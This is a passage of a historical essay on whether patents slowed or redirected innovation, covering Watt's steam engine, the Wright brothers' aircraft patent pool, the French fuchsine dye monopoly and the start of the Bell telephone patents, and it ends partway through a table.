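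Bottomley also thinks the patent encouraged Watt and Boulton to develop the engine and bring it to market. Boulton's hesitation in 1775 supports this view. Boldrin and Levine answer that the business had broken even by 1783, when the original patent would have expired. The extension may have persuaded Boulton to invest, but it may also have lasted much longer than he turned out to need.

The patent did not stop people from inventing. William Symington patented an engine in 1787 that condensed the steam at the bottom of the cylinder, beneath a second, floating piston. In trials at a lead mine in 1791, two of his engines had duties of about 17 million, against 20 to 22 million for two of Watt's. Watt himself had to invent around James Pickard's patent on using a crank to make a steam engine turn a wheel, so he designed a set of gears to do the same job. Boulton and Watt generally switched to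 the crank after Pickard's patent expired in 1794.

### How the patent may have led to high-pressure steam

In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, Selgin and Turner (2011) accept that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800. They attribute the delay to causes other than Watt's patent, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous.

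High-pressure steam also faced practical obstacles. The usual boiler of the time, the waggon boiler, could not withstand high pressure. Bartrip writes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that rolled iron plates for better boilers became readily available in about 1795. According to an old biography of Watt on the website Electric Scotland, he could not use high pressure chiefly because steam leaked past the piston. The United States, where Watt's patent did not apply, offers a rough check. Nuvolari dates the high-pressure engine of the American inventor Oliver Evans to 1804, no earlier than the British ones. This suggests that something besides the patent was holding the technology back, although American workshops had less experience building engines.

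Selgin and Turner go further and suggest that the patent may have hastened the development of high-pressure steam by giving the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick a reason to invent around it. Watt's engine needed a condenser because much of its power came from the vacuum. High-pressure steam can push the piston by itself, so the engine can release it into the air afterwards and needs no condenser. Trevithick introduced an engine of this kind around 1800, using steam at about 25 pounds per square inch. It burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's, but it was smaller and cheaper to install. If Trevithick had been free to use the condenser, he would have had less reason to try an engine that used more fuel.

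Trevithick knew about the patent first-hand. Grace's Guide, a website on British industrial history, says he went to London in about 1796 to give evidence in the Watt lawsuits and made his first high-pressure models the same year.

This explanation works only if the patent was narrow enough to get around. *Intellectual Steam* (Organizations and Markets, 2010) reports Selgin and Turner's argument that the law of the time did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt's protected only a specific device, the condenser. But during the lawsuits, Watt announced in the Bristol newspapers that his patent also covered any piston pressed by steam, which would have included Trevithick's. Trevithick's timing fits either reading, since he was making models while the patent was in force but introduced his full-size engine only as it ended.

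The patent was a clearer obstacle to the engine that came next. In 1812 Trevithick built a pumping engine that combined high-pressure steam with Watt's condenser, and this became the standard design in Cornwall. In the 1790s he would have needed Boulton and Watt's permission to build it lawfully.

### Cornwall after 1800

Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt as soon as the patent ended, but the mines' engines did not improve immediately. Nuvolari describes a decade in which the owners enjoyed no longer paying fees and neglected their machinery. When the mine manager Joel Lean began inspecting engines in 1811, the three pumping engines at Dolcoath mine had duties of only 13, 8 and 8 million.

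That year a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the performance of their engines, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. It listed each engine's duty, its main technical features and how its operators ran it. Engineers had no good theory of why some engines used less coal than others, so they learned by copying the best ones and making small changes. Trevithick did not patent his 1812 engine, so others were free to copy it.

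| Date | Engines | Duty, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Newcomen engines, average | 5.6 |
| 1772 | Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 9.45 |
| From 1776 | Watt's pumping engine, early and settled designs | 18, then 26 |
| 1792 | Two Watt engines in Cornwall | 32 and 35 |
| 1811 | Three engines at Dolcoath | 13, 8 and 8 |
| 1821 | Cornish engines, average and best | 28 and 47 |
| 1844 | Cornish engines, average and best | over 50 and over 100 |

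The figures are not perfectly comparable, because a bushel of coal weighed 94 pounds in Cornwall and 84 in Newcastle, where Smeaton's coal came from. Engineers elsewhere also thought the Cornish results were too good to be true. One of them, G. H. Palmer, used the accepted but mistaken theory of heat to calculate in 1838 that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. More seriously, the reporters may have favoured particular engineers. Lean's sons began publishing separate reports in 1827, and the historian Bridget Howard suspects they had quarrelled over honesty. Nuvolari looked at the engines that one brother took with him and found no major change in their duties between the four months before the split and the four months after.

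Cornish engineers largely stopped patenting. They took out 12 of Britain's 128 steam patents up to 1812, but only 9 of the 1,007 from 1813 to 1852, when Cornish engines were the most efficient in the country. Arthur Woolf tried to charge a share of fuel savings for his patented compound engine, as Boulton and Watt had done, but most mine owners waited for the patent to expire in 1818. He did not patent the better valve he invented in 1823.

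The table alone does not show how much the patent slowed progress. The patent ended all over Britain in 1800, but in the manufacturing districts of the north, where coal was cheaper, Watt's low-pressure engine remained the favourite until the late 1840s. Cornwall's engines improved only after an eleven-year gap, when, at about the same time, the mines began sharing results and adopted high-pressure steam, and a copper boom paid for new engines on which to try out ideas.

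Cornwall was also unusually well suited to sharing. Investors there often owned parts of several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, so a good engineer wanted everyone to see his results. People suggested similar reports for the engines in textile mills, but for decades nobody produced them. The end of the patent probably made the Cornish improvements possible, since they built on Watt's condenser, but other changes had to follow before engineers made those improvements. Nuvolari thinks the mine owners chose to share partly because of their bad experience with Boulton and Watt.

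### Boiler explosions

Watt strongly opposed high-pressure steam. He feared that exploding boilers would turn the public against all steam power. He may also have had a commercial motive, since the historian Richard Hills suggests he knew that high-pressure engines could work without his condenser.

He was right about the danger. Bartrip explains that eighteenth-century boilers seldom exploded because they rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch. From the early nineteenth century, Trevithick and others used more than 30. The recorded accidents in Britain then rose as follows:

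| Decade | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

Better records and the growing number of boilers explain part of the increase, but Bartrip finds that deaths rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869. High pressure was not the only cause. In his 1872 collection, *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, the boiler inspector Marten says that perhaps no type had exploded more often than the old haystack boiler, which was common but had a weak shape.

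The patent years were fairly safe, then, but they seem to have produced little knowledge of how to use high-pressure steam safely. Watt did adapt the governor, which kept an engine at a steady speed, and his assistant John Southern invented the indicator, which drew a graph of the pressure inside the cylinder. The firm kept the indicator secret for about thirty years. Neither device helped anyone judge how thick a boiler had to be to hold steam at 40 pounds per square inch, and engineers could not learn much about high-pressure boilers while hardly anybody was running one. Gan's model depends on safety knowledge growing during a delay, but most knowledge of steam safety came later, from accidents.

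In 1815 a cast-iron boiler in London exploded because one side was too thin. A parliamentary committee investigated, and in 1817 it recommended wrought iron, regular inspection and two safety valves on every boiler, each set to open at a third of the boiler's test pressure. Designs also improved with use. Trevithick's Cornish boiler of about 1811 had a single large flue running through the water, which tended to collapse at around 50 pounds per square inch. In 1844 William Fairbairn and a partner patented a version with two smaller flues that could withstand up to 300 pounds per square inch.

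Stronger boilers did not protect against careless owners. Some operators put bricks on the safety valves to get more pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Marten counted 1,046 explosions up to 1866, including those on ships and railways, which killed 4,076 people. He assigned a cause to 649 of the explosions. In 137 of those, the pressure was too high because somebody had wedged or overloaded the safety valve or been careless in some other way.

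Until the 1880s, the only official way to investigate a factory explosion was a coroner's inquest, which required a death, and the jurors seldom understood boilers. In 1855 steam users in Manchester founded an association, modelled on *Lean's Engine Reporter*, to report on the safety and efficiency of their boilers, but only a small share of boiler owners joined. The American government did more to spread knowledge. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboats on the western rivers, finds that their boilers became steadily safer for each mile a person travelled, and that the government's published research may have contributed more than its regulations did.

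## The Wright brothers' aircraft patent and the pool of 1917

Watt kept exclusive control until his patent expired, and Parliament had lengthened its term. The Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aircraft was also broad, and American courts upheld it. But in 1917, six years before the patent was due to expire, the US government pushed its owner into sharing it, because the armed forces wanted thousands of aircraft for the First World War. Many historians have written that the patent held American aviation back until then, though others now think it made little difference.

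### What the Wrights patented

Wilbur and Orville Wright applied for their patent in March 1903 and received it in May 1906. Other people had already built wings, rudders and light engines, but no one had solved the problem of balance. A gust could tip an aircraft sideways, and pilots had no dependable way to level it again. The Wrights used cables to twist, or warp, the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and got more lift.

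In *Wright Co. v. Paulhan*, the federal judge Hand (1910) explained why warping the wings alone was not enough. Suppose the left wing drops and the pilot increases its angle. The wing gets more lift but also more drag, so it slows down and the aircraft starts turning left. The right wing is now moving faster and rises even further. If the pilot also turns the rudder to the right, the turning stops and the extra lift can raise the left wing. Several of the patent's claims covered this combination of wing movement and rudder, while claim 3 covered the wing movement alone. The Wrights also wrote that their invention included any construction that changed the angles of the two wing edges in opposite directions.

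Their main rival, the engine builder Glenn Curtiss, used ailerons instead of warping his wings. These were small hinged surfaces at the sides of the aircraft that tilted while the wings stayed rigid. According to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), Alexander Graham Bell suggested ailerons to a group of experimenters that included Curtiss, and French builders had already used them. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909.

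Curtiss argued that ailerons were a different invention and that his pilots used the rudder only for steering. Another judge, Hazel, rejected both arguments in *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co* (1913). He called the Wrights pioneers because they had succeeded where everyone before them had failed. This mattered because a pioneer patent could give its owner broader rights than most (Haber and Lamoreaux, 2021, *The Battle Over Patents*). It could cover "equivalents", meaning machines that did substantially the same thing in substantially the same way. Hand had already called ailerons "an obvious equivalent" of warping.

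The pilots disagreed about whether they needed the rudder for balance. One said he had flown two miles after his rudder wires broke. But Lieutenant Milling, an army pilot, had tried to raise a low wing in gusty weather with the ailerons alone, and the aircraft levelled only when he moved the rudder. Hazel concluded that Curtiss's pilots used the rudder for balance at least sometimes. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co.* (1914), and ruled that a machine that infringes only part of the time still infringes.

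Curtiss kept building aircraft even though the Wrights' patent covered nearly every practical way of keeping one level. His lawyer, W. Benton Crisp, had him make a small change to the way his ailerons worked, which forced the Wright company to start a new lawsuit. *The Patent Pool*, a history on a website about the brothers, reports that Curtiss had sales of $6 million in 1915 and $11 million in orders by October 1916.

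### The case that the patent held America back

NASA's *Model Research* (2024), an official history that Alex Roland first published in 1985, gives the traditional account. Lawsuits and threats of lawsuits frightened many manufacturers out of the business. Curtiss demanded royalties on his own patents, partly in retaliation, and aircraft became very expensive. Orville sold the company in 1915, three years after Wilbur died. In December 1916 its successor, Wright-Martin, told manufacturers to pay 5 percent of the price of every aircraft they sold, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Because of that minimum, a small firm with $50,000 of annual sales would have owed 20 percent of its sales.

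Meanwhile the Europeans had moved well ahead. Wright biographer Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), writes that every American airman who went into combat flew a European design, except for naval crews in Curtiss flying boats. The Wrights' patent lasted only 17 years and its owners shared it after 11, so Boldrin and Levine, the critics of Watt's patent, can't be right that the Wrights blocked innovation for nearly 20 years.

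Katznelson and Howells reject this account entirely in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015). They argue that patents did not block manufacturers in a market where the government was the dominant buyer, and that officials invented the crisis to get patented technology cheaply. In a 2014 summary on the Oxford University Press blog, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth*, they trace the traditional account to letters that officials wrote in 1917 without supporting evidence. They also say that the Wrights licensed the patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing.

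Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, agrees with them and adds figures. Between 1908 and 1913, Germany and France each spent $22 million on military aviation, and Russia spent $12 million. The United States spent $430,000, about a fiftieth of the German or French figure. Between 1909 and 1917, the US military bought 232 aircraft from Curtiss, the accused infringer, and 26 from Wright, the patent's owner.

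Barnett's count of firms entering the American industry is harder to interpret. The table sets his minimum figures beside the progress of the lawsuit:

| Year | New aircraft makers | The suit against Curtiss |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 23 | The Wrights sue |
| 1910 | 52 | Hazel bans sales in January; a higher court suspends the ban in June |
| 1911 | 64 | No ban in force |
| 1912 | 43 | No ban in force |
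| 1913 | 29 | Hazel's final ruling for the Wrights |
| 1914 | 19 | The Wrights win the appeal |

Barnett describes this as a steady flow of new firms, and it shows that the lawsuit did not stop firms from entering the industry. But the number fell by 70 percent between 1911 and 1914, and it was lowest in the year the Wrights won their appeal. The courts cannot fully explain the fall, because it began in 1912, when Curtiss was free to sell and the final ruling was still a year away. Many people who had been keen to build aircraft in 1910 may have lost interest when they learned that aircraft crashed often and had few buyers.

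### Which account is more convincing

Weak demand probably explains most of the gap with Europe. An industry whose government spends a fiftieth as much as its rivals' will fall behind even if nobody owns a patent. Crouch has no doubt that America was far behind by 1917, but finds little solid evidence that the lawsuits were the reason. The royalty demand of December 1916 came too late to explain a gap that had opened years earlier. The Wrights also licensed their patents in Europe, so the industry there was not free of them either.

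NASA's history reports that the army ordered 366 aircraft in 1916 and received only 64, so by then demand was no longer the only problem. The shortfall could support the traditional account, but American manufacturers also lacked a satisfactory engine, which the Wright patent did not cover. The naval officer Mark Bristol told manufacturers at a meeting to "get a motor, no matter what it costs!"

Still, "myth" is too strong a word. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), by a former patent counsel to a computer-industry association, accuses Katznelson and Howells of treating the $10,000 demand as known only from the officials' letters. It cites a *New York Times* report of the demand, published on December 19, 1916, weeks before the officials wrote, in which Wright-Martin's president said that firms unable to pay could not make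 good airplanes. Another newspaper complained in 1914 that aviation had been "dormant" since the court's decision. Newspapers can exaggerate too, but officials did not make up these complaints in 1917.

The legal protection for manufacturers also had gaps, so a cautious investor in 1915 could reasonably have stayed away from the industry. An act of 1910 let patent owners claim compensation from the government when it used their inventions, and a court ruled in 1914 that they could not get an injunction against government contractors. Barnett thinks this severely limited Wright's power. But by his figures, the military bought only 31 percent of American aircraft in 1914, 15 percent in 1915 and 35 percent in 1916. In 1918 the Supreme Court rejected the reading of the act that had protected contractors, and Congress had to restore the protection.

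The patent seems to have slowed American aviation slightly before 1917, and it could have slowed small firms more if Wright-Martin had collected its minimum fee. It is less clear whether the patent slowed invention. Barnett cites a 1912 survey reporting that Wright and Curtiss let people use their technology for free in experiments, and the number of aircraft patents rose sharply during the lawsuit.

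None of this seems to have had much to do with safety. The patent covered a device that kept pilots from crashing, so its owner could have licensed it only to careful builders. The president's remark about good airplanes came closest to that idea in the dispute, but he was asking for money.

### How the government got its pool

In January 1917 Franklin D. Roosevelt, then a senior Navy Department official, and his counterpart in the War Department asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics to find a way to resolve the patent dispute. Congress had created the committee in 1915 to study the problems of flight, and it had no authority over the aircraft business. One member suggested compulsory licensing, which legally requires a patent owner to let others use its invention. The committee instead asked Congress for $1 million to acquire any aircraft patents the government needed, "by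 purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise". Condemnation means taking property and compensating its owner. Congress agreed in little more than a month.

The committee then offered manufacturers a patent pool like the one carmakers already had. Charles Walcott, the committee's leading member, expected the armed forces to need 4,000 aircraft a year by 1919. At the proposed royalty of $135 an aircraft, Wright-Martin would have earned $540,000 a year. After the United States entered the war in April, its allies began to talk of ten times as many planes, which would have raised that to $5.4 million. Talks among the manufacturers broke down over the terms, and the committee stepped in again to limit the payments.

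The manufacturers set up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association in July 1917 to run the pool. It had eight founding members, including Curtiss and Wright-Martin, and was open to any "responsible" manufacturer. Bittlingmayer sets out the terms:

- Every member licensed all its aircraft patents to every other member. There were 130 patents at the start, covering the structure of the aircraft but excluding engines and instruments.
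- Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built. Wright-Martin got $135, Curtiss $40 and the association $25.
- Payments to Wright-Martin would stop when they reached $2 million or when its patent expired. Curtiss would then get $175 an aircraft, up to its own limit of $2 million or the end of its patent in 1933.
- Later patents were normally free to members as well. An inventor who thought a patent deserved a royalty could ask a board of three arbitrators.

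The $2 million limit mattered a great deal because Wright-Martin would have reached it after about 15,000 aircraft at $135 per aircraft, and American factories built more than 14,000 in 1918 alone. That year the Secretary of the Navy reminded the association that Congress had voted money to buy the patents compulsorily, and the association halved the royalty. Wright and Curtiss had each received their $2 million by 1933.

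Wright-Martin could charge for its invention but could no longer decide who used it. Members also gave up control of their future inventions, and a firm that left the pool had to leave its existing patents in it. Between 1929 and 1935, inventors brought 159 patents to the arbitrators, who refused payment on 87 and awarded it on 51.

### Who gained power, and what happened to progress

The government gained the most. According to Katznelson and Howells' summary, the pool cut Wright-Martin's royalty to about 1 percent, although Congress regarded 5 percent as fair even for patents owned by wartime enemies. A patent owner had little power to bargain with the government, which was about to buy nearly every aircraft in the country and could also take the patent.

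Among the manufacturers, Curtiss did especially well from the pool. It no longer faced a lawsuit it had been losing, and its lawyer, Crisp, was apparently the pool's main designer. Critics immediately called the pool an "air trust". The attorney general declared it legal in October 1917, and later investigations also cleared it, but even its defenders admitted that it favoured large firms over independent inventors. A private monopoly had also been possible, since the Wright company reportedly tried to merge with Curtiss in 1916 and gave up for fear of antitrust law.

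Katznelson and Howells suggest that the pool may have depressed invention, a hypothesis they leave for others to test. Their evidence is that patenting fell and sales grew little for a decade afterwards. Sales are poor evidence for this. Barnett reports that output fell to 263 aircraft in 1922 as military orders disappeared, and no patent system could have prevented that.

The longer record does not suggest that sharing patents stopped progress. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, cites an estimate that the cost of flying one airline seat one mile fell tenfold between 1933 and 1970, while the pool was running. Manufacturers also competed hard for customers. Douglas's share of the planes in American airline fleets rose from zero in 1932 to 93 percent in 1944, then fell to 27 percent in 1965. The Justice Department sued the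 association in 1972, arguing that firms would have done more research without the pool, and the association gave up the pool in 1975. But Mowery finds little evidence that patents strongly influenced the pace of innovation in commercial aircraft. Many of the improvements came from government-funded research, so the industry depended less on patents to reward inventors.

### A national patent in an international race

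American courts could stop a New York factory from using the Wright patent, but they couldn't slow Germany's aircraft production. This hardly mattered to the US government while it had little interest in flying, and it left the patent alone for ten years. Once it expected to go to war, any delay at home became a military disadvantage. The government then got from Wright-Martin's royalty demand to a working pool in seven months by threatening to condemn patents, without having to condemn any.

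Officials may have wanted faster production, as in the traditional account, or lower prices, as Katznelson and Howells argue. Either way, the patent owner depended on the state to enforce its rights, and the state had become its biggest customer. A patent is therefore a weak way to slow a race between countries. A government is most likely to override it when the race is most intense. The government could also have taken control of the technology, as it later did with the atomic bomb, but in 1917 it wanted as many firms as possible building aircraft.

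Britain paid to remove the same patent as an obstacle. The Ashburton Guardian's *An American's Gift to England* (1916) reports that the British government paid £15,000 in royalties for military aircraft early in the war. Orville Wright then let every manufacturer in the British Empire use the patent free. Two months later, the company that had bought his American rights sent out its demand for $10,000 a year.

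## The French dye monopoly of the 1860s

In the 1860s, several French chemists who faced a patent on fuchsine, a red dye, moved to Switzerland and made it there. Chastrette (2009), in *La découverte de la fuchsine*, blames the patent owners' lawsuits for driving firms out of France, which he says did the country great harm. If he is right, the monopoly did more to move dye making abroad than to slow it. But Swiss and German dye makers had other advantages, and some of the people who moved had reasons other than the patent.

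### A patent on a colour

The English student William Perkin started the synthetic dye industry in 1856, when he accidentally made a purple dye from aniline, a chemical from coal tar. He missed the deadline for a French patent, so French firms could copy it. Chemists began mixing aniline with other substances in search of new colours.

In 1858 François Emmanuel Verguin, who managed a dye works near Lyon, discovered a red dye. He offered it to the owner, Louis Raffard, who refused to pay for something Verguin had invented in Raffard's factory with Raffard's materials. Verguin sold it to the Renard brothers, silk dyers in Lyon, for 300,000 francs. In April 1859 they took out a 15-year patent, which described boiling aniline with tin chloride for 15 to 20 minutes. They named the dye fuchsine, after the fuchsia flower. Chromobase's *Fuchsine and Fashion* describes it as a dark green solid that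 dyed cotton and silk in shades from magenta to bright pink.

The Renards wrote that nobody could make their red from aniline, by any method or with any chemicals, without infringing their patent. They were claiming a product patent, which covers a substance however it is made. A process patent covers only one way of making a substance, so a rival who finds another way can sell the same thing.

Rivals found other ways to make the dye within months. Jean Gerber-Keller of Mulhouse patented a process using mercury nitrate in October 1859, and in January 1860 two English chemists separately patented one using arsenic acid. Herzog (1951), in *Die Anfänge der schweizerischen Farbenindustrie*, reports that the Renards' side got 15 kilograms of dye from 100 of aniline, when other processes easily gave 30. An English firm reached 42, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Old King Coal Part 4*. Aniline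 cost at least 12 francs a kilogram in 1862, so the aniline for each kilogram of dye cost at least 80 francs at a 15 percent yield and at least 40 at 30 percent. If the Renards had held only a process patent, the more efficient makers could have undercut them.

Gerber-Keller and others held French patents on their processes, although some later accounts say that French law protected only products. The Renards held a blocking patent, so these inventors could not use their own processes in France without the Renards' permission.

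The Renards sued their competitors, who argued that the red was not new. August Wilhelm Hofmann, Perkin's professor in London, had described a crimson substance made from aniline in September 1858. Three French chemists compared it with fuchsine and wrongly concluded that the two had nothing in common, which helped the Renards in court. On 31 March 1863 the Imperial Court of Paris accepted that scientists had known of a red from aniline since the 1840s. It still sided with the Renards, because nobody had produced the red industrially before their patent. The US Supreme Court had refused Morse's similarly broad claim on the telegraph.

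At least one French maker, Coupier, invented around the patent. He showed that he used no aniline, only toluidines, related chemicals that commercial aniline usually contained.

### La Fuchsine

One of the lawsuits concerned a blue dye made from fuchsine. The parties settled it in December 1863 by founding a joint company, La Fuchsine, with 4 million francs in capital and the participation of the bank Crédit Lyonnais. Van den Belt (1992), in *Why monopoly failed*, writes that contemporaries considered it one of the most impressive dye firms in Europe, and that nobody could have foreseen its failure. By 1868 it was virtually bankrupt. Poirrier of Saint-Denis, the manufacturer who bought it that year, was one of those who had moved fuchsine production to Switzerland.

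Foreign competition was probably a large part of the trouble. The patent kept rivals out of France but didn't protect the company's exports, and prices were collapsing. According to a report on the Paris exhibition of 1867, which Chastrette cites, the price of the main colouring matter in fuchsine had fallen from 250–300 francs a kilogram in 1862 to 25–30. Aniline had also fallen, to at most 3.50 francs a kilogram. If La Fuchsine was still getting a 15 percent yield, it could have been spending 23 francs on aniline alone to make a kilogram of product worth 25 to 30. Its yield may have been higher, since the Renards had bought a French patent on the arsenic process in 1861.

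The fall in price is also evidence that the monopoly did not slow the dye industry as a whole. ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008) counts eight companies making synthetic dyes in the industry's second year and 68 by 1864. New greens, greys, browns and blacks appeared between 1862 and 1867.

### Who moved, and why

Murmann (2002), in *The coevolution of industries and national institutions*, compiled a database of every dye firm in the main producing countries before the First World War. France had five new firms in 1858, when Britain had only Perkin's firm, and France led the world in new dyes until 1862. Murmann blames the patent ruling for the shakeout that followed. The patent's owners got the police to close many firms, at least seven firms moved production to Switzerland, and others could make only minor dyes. He says La Fuchsine won the case, but the Renards won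 the Paris ruling nine months before that company existed.

By November 1862 the chemist Adolphe Würtz was already complaining that the best dye makers of Paris, Lyon and Mulhouse had gone abroad because the monopoly prevented them from supplying their foreign customers. Under the patent they could not make fuchsine in France even for export, while a factory in Basel was free to sell it to the same buyers.

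Herzog's history of the Basel works gives a more mixed picture of why people came:

| Maker | Began in or near Basel | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandre Clavel | 1859 | Had lived in Basel since 1838; made fuchsine with the Renards' agreement |
| J. J. Müller-Pack | 1859 | Worked for the Basel trading firm Geigy |
| Gaspard Dollfus | 1860 | Processed by-products of the gasworks he had built |
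| Ferdinand Petersen | 1862 | Nobody sued him, but the Seine flowed too slowly to carry off his arsenic waste |
| Jean Gerber-Keller | By 1864 | Lost his patent lawsuit |
| Louis Durand | 1865 | Left his job as works manager at La Fuchsine to run Clavel's fuchsine works |

Only Gerber-Keller clearly came because of the patent. Dollfus and Durand are on Murmann's list of French firms that moved, but one was in Basel before the main rulings and the other had been working for the monopolist. The list also includes Monnet, whom the Renards had sued, but Herzog dates Monnet's factory near Geneva to 1869, after La Fuchsine had failed. Herzog covers only part of the industry, and Würtz's long list of departures suggests that the patent drove out others. Still, "at least seven" may overstate the number.

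Most of Basel's later growth was new work rather than work taken from its French neighbours. Streith (2018), in *RegioTriRhena. Chemical and pharmaceutical industries and the Mulhouse Chemistry School*, reports 530 chemical industry jobs around Basel and in nearby Alsace in 1860, and 1,950 in 1890. The Basel area's share rose from 13 percent to 61 percent, or from about 70 jobs to nearly 1,200. Over the same period, the Alsatian towns of Thann and Mulhouse also grew, from about 460 jobs to 600. These figures cover all chemicals and leave out Lyon and Paris, so they can't show what the dye makers there lost.

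Dye-making remained dangerous after it moved. Makers came to rely on arsenic acid to produce fuchsine, and they were careless with the waste. Novartis' *Ecstasy of colors*, a company history, says that seven people living near Müller-Pack's works fell ill with arsenic poisoning. A trial in 1864 ruined him, and he had to build pipes to take the waste to the Rhine. Basel's authorities had already shut Clavel's works in the city because of its fumes, so he built a new one outside the city.

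There is little sign that the monopoly made production safer in France. A firm that controlled every way of making the dye could have insisted on the least poisonous one, but the Renards bought the arsenic patent. Van den Belt cites an 1863 French medical study of an epidemic among workers who made fuchsine.

### How much the patent explains

By 1870 Germany had about half the world market for synthetic dyes. The countries' patent rules line up neatly with what happened next:

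| Country | Protection for dyes in the 1860s | Later rules | World market share in 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Courts enforced a patent on the dye itself | | 1.2% |
| Britain | Patents available, but a rival got the English fuchsine patent annulled | | 3.1% |
| Switzerland | None | A patent law from 1887, but no protection for chemical products until 1907 | 6.2% |
| Germany | No effective protection | From 1877, patents on processes but not on chemical products | About 85% |

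An old newspaper article, *Manufacture of Dye Stuffs*, explains that the gap in Swiss law lasted so long partly because lawmakers would allow patents only on things that an inventor could represent materially. This excluded chemical processes. German firms could copy foreign dyes freely until the patent law of 1877. After that, a German inventor could keep others from using a new process, but a competitor with good chemists could still look for a different one. All the larger German dye firms set up research laboratories after the law took effect.

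Murmann writes in *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* that British and French firms led the dye industry together for its first eight years. Britain had no lasting monopoly on fuchsine, yet its firms also lost nearly all of their share. France would therefore probably have fallen behind Germany even if the Renards had claimed only their process, though perhaps later and by less.

Coal does not explain the French decline either. Germany mined nearly twice as much as France in 1859, but Britain mined six times as much as Germany, and the Germans imported much of their coal tar from Britain. Switzerland had no coal at all. Local demand should have favoured France, which had more than four times Germany's cotton-spinning capacity in 1852 and the world's leading fashion industry. Basel had capital because it had grown rich on silk ribbons, and eight local citizens joined Clavel in founding his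 new company in 1864. But La Fuchsine had 4 million francs and a bank behind it, so French dye making was not short of money when it began to decline.

Murmann attributes German success mainly to the supply of chemists. Germany had about 30 university and technical departments teaching organic chemistry, and they trained more people than academic jobs could absorb. France had two centres. Théophile-Jules Pelouze, whose private Paris laboratory had trained many of the industry's chemists, died in 1867, and nobody continued his teaching. For years afterwards, France produced hardly any chemists who could start a dye firm. Switzerland had strong organic chemistry in Zurich and Geneva. Basel's university mattered less at first, since its first professor to work with the local industry took his post only after 1868, according to Streith.

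Brenner and Murmann (2017), in *Using Simulation Experiments to Test Historical Explanations*, used a computer model to test three explanations for Germany's dominance: its large number of chemists at the start, universities that responded quickly to the industry's needs, and its late and narrow patent law. Only the explanation about universities held up in nearly all plausible historical settings. The result depends on how they modeled the industry, but it counts against giving patent law most of the credit.

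None of these historians estimates how much of the move the patent caused. It directly caused some departures, and it probably explains much of France's slump in the mid-1860s, before Pelouze died. It does not explain the next forty years well, because the French industry never recovered, even though La Fuchsine had collapsed by 1868 and the patent's 15 years would have ended in 1874. By then the Gerbers, Durand and Petersen had settled around Basel, and Mulhouse had become German after the war of 1870–71. Monnet's works eventually returned to France, where it became part of a Lyon chemical company.

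### Why moving was so easy

A dye maker who moved abroad could take most of his knowledge with him. Herzog writes that before Gerber-Keller applied for his patent, a chemist living in the same house sold the process to buyers in Paris, Lyon and several German states. One of the buyers resold it to Perkin. Relocating is harder when the knowledge is spread among hundreds of specialists who would all have to move together.

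The equipment was also cheap. Geigy's small fuchsine works of 1865 had four metal crystallising vessels, and two years later it was making about 200 kilograms a day. Petersen rented part of an existing factory. Clavel's works still had only 30 employees when he sold it in 1873. If a dye works had taken years to build, more of the French makers might have settled with the Renards or waited for the patent to expire.

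The makers could also buy their materials in Switzerland. Basel's gasworks sold its tar cheaply. *Innovation & Sustainability*, from the Swiss industry association scienceindustries, notes that Basel and Geneva were border cities on important rivers. The Renards controlled the right to make the dye but none of the materials that went into it. Crossing the border would have helped the makers little if they had needed inputs that are hard to replace, as AI developers need advanced chips.

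The refugees had buyers close by among Basel's silk-ribbon makers and the textile mills of southern Germany. If the Swiss had recognised French patents, the refugees would have had to go further, probably away from these customers.

But they could not legally send the dye back to France while the patent was in force. Raffard, whose factory was probably where Verguin discovered fuchsine, made the dye in Switzerland and imported it into France. He lost every lawsuit, which ruined him and forced him to sell his factory near Lyon.

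## The Bell System, the telephone and the transistor

Alexander Graham Bell's American patents gave their owner a firmer hold on its market than the Renards had on fuchsine, because French dye makers could escape a patent by moving to Basel, while a telephone company has to work where its customers live. From 1879 until the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, the Bell System, a group of companies, decided where Americans could have telephones and how much they paid. Its parent company, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), later regained most of this control without those patents and kept it until the government broke up the Bell System in 1984. During that later period, AT&T's laboratory invented the transistor, and an antitrust case led the company to share thousands of patents.

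### When the telephone patents ended

Bell's first patent claimed a way of sending speech by making an electric current rise and fall in the same pattern as the sound. The Supreme Court had refused Morse's broadest claim, but it read Bell's as covering every telephone that used such a current, as Scientific American explained when the patents were running out. The ruling left rivals very little room to invent around the patent. It expired in March 1893, and a second patent, on the instrument itself, expired in January 1894.

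Richard Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* describes the monopoly years as very profitable and otherwise stagnant. Dividends averaged 15 percent a year. The company mostly served customers within a mile of an exchange, usually in a city's business district, and it largely ignored homes, suburbs and farms. Gabel was a US government official who thought people had written off telephone competition too easily, so he was not neutral, but his figures show a clear change:

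| End of year | Telephones in the United States | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 48,000 | |
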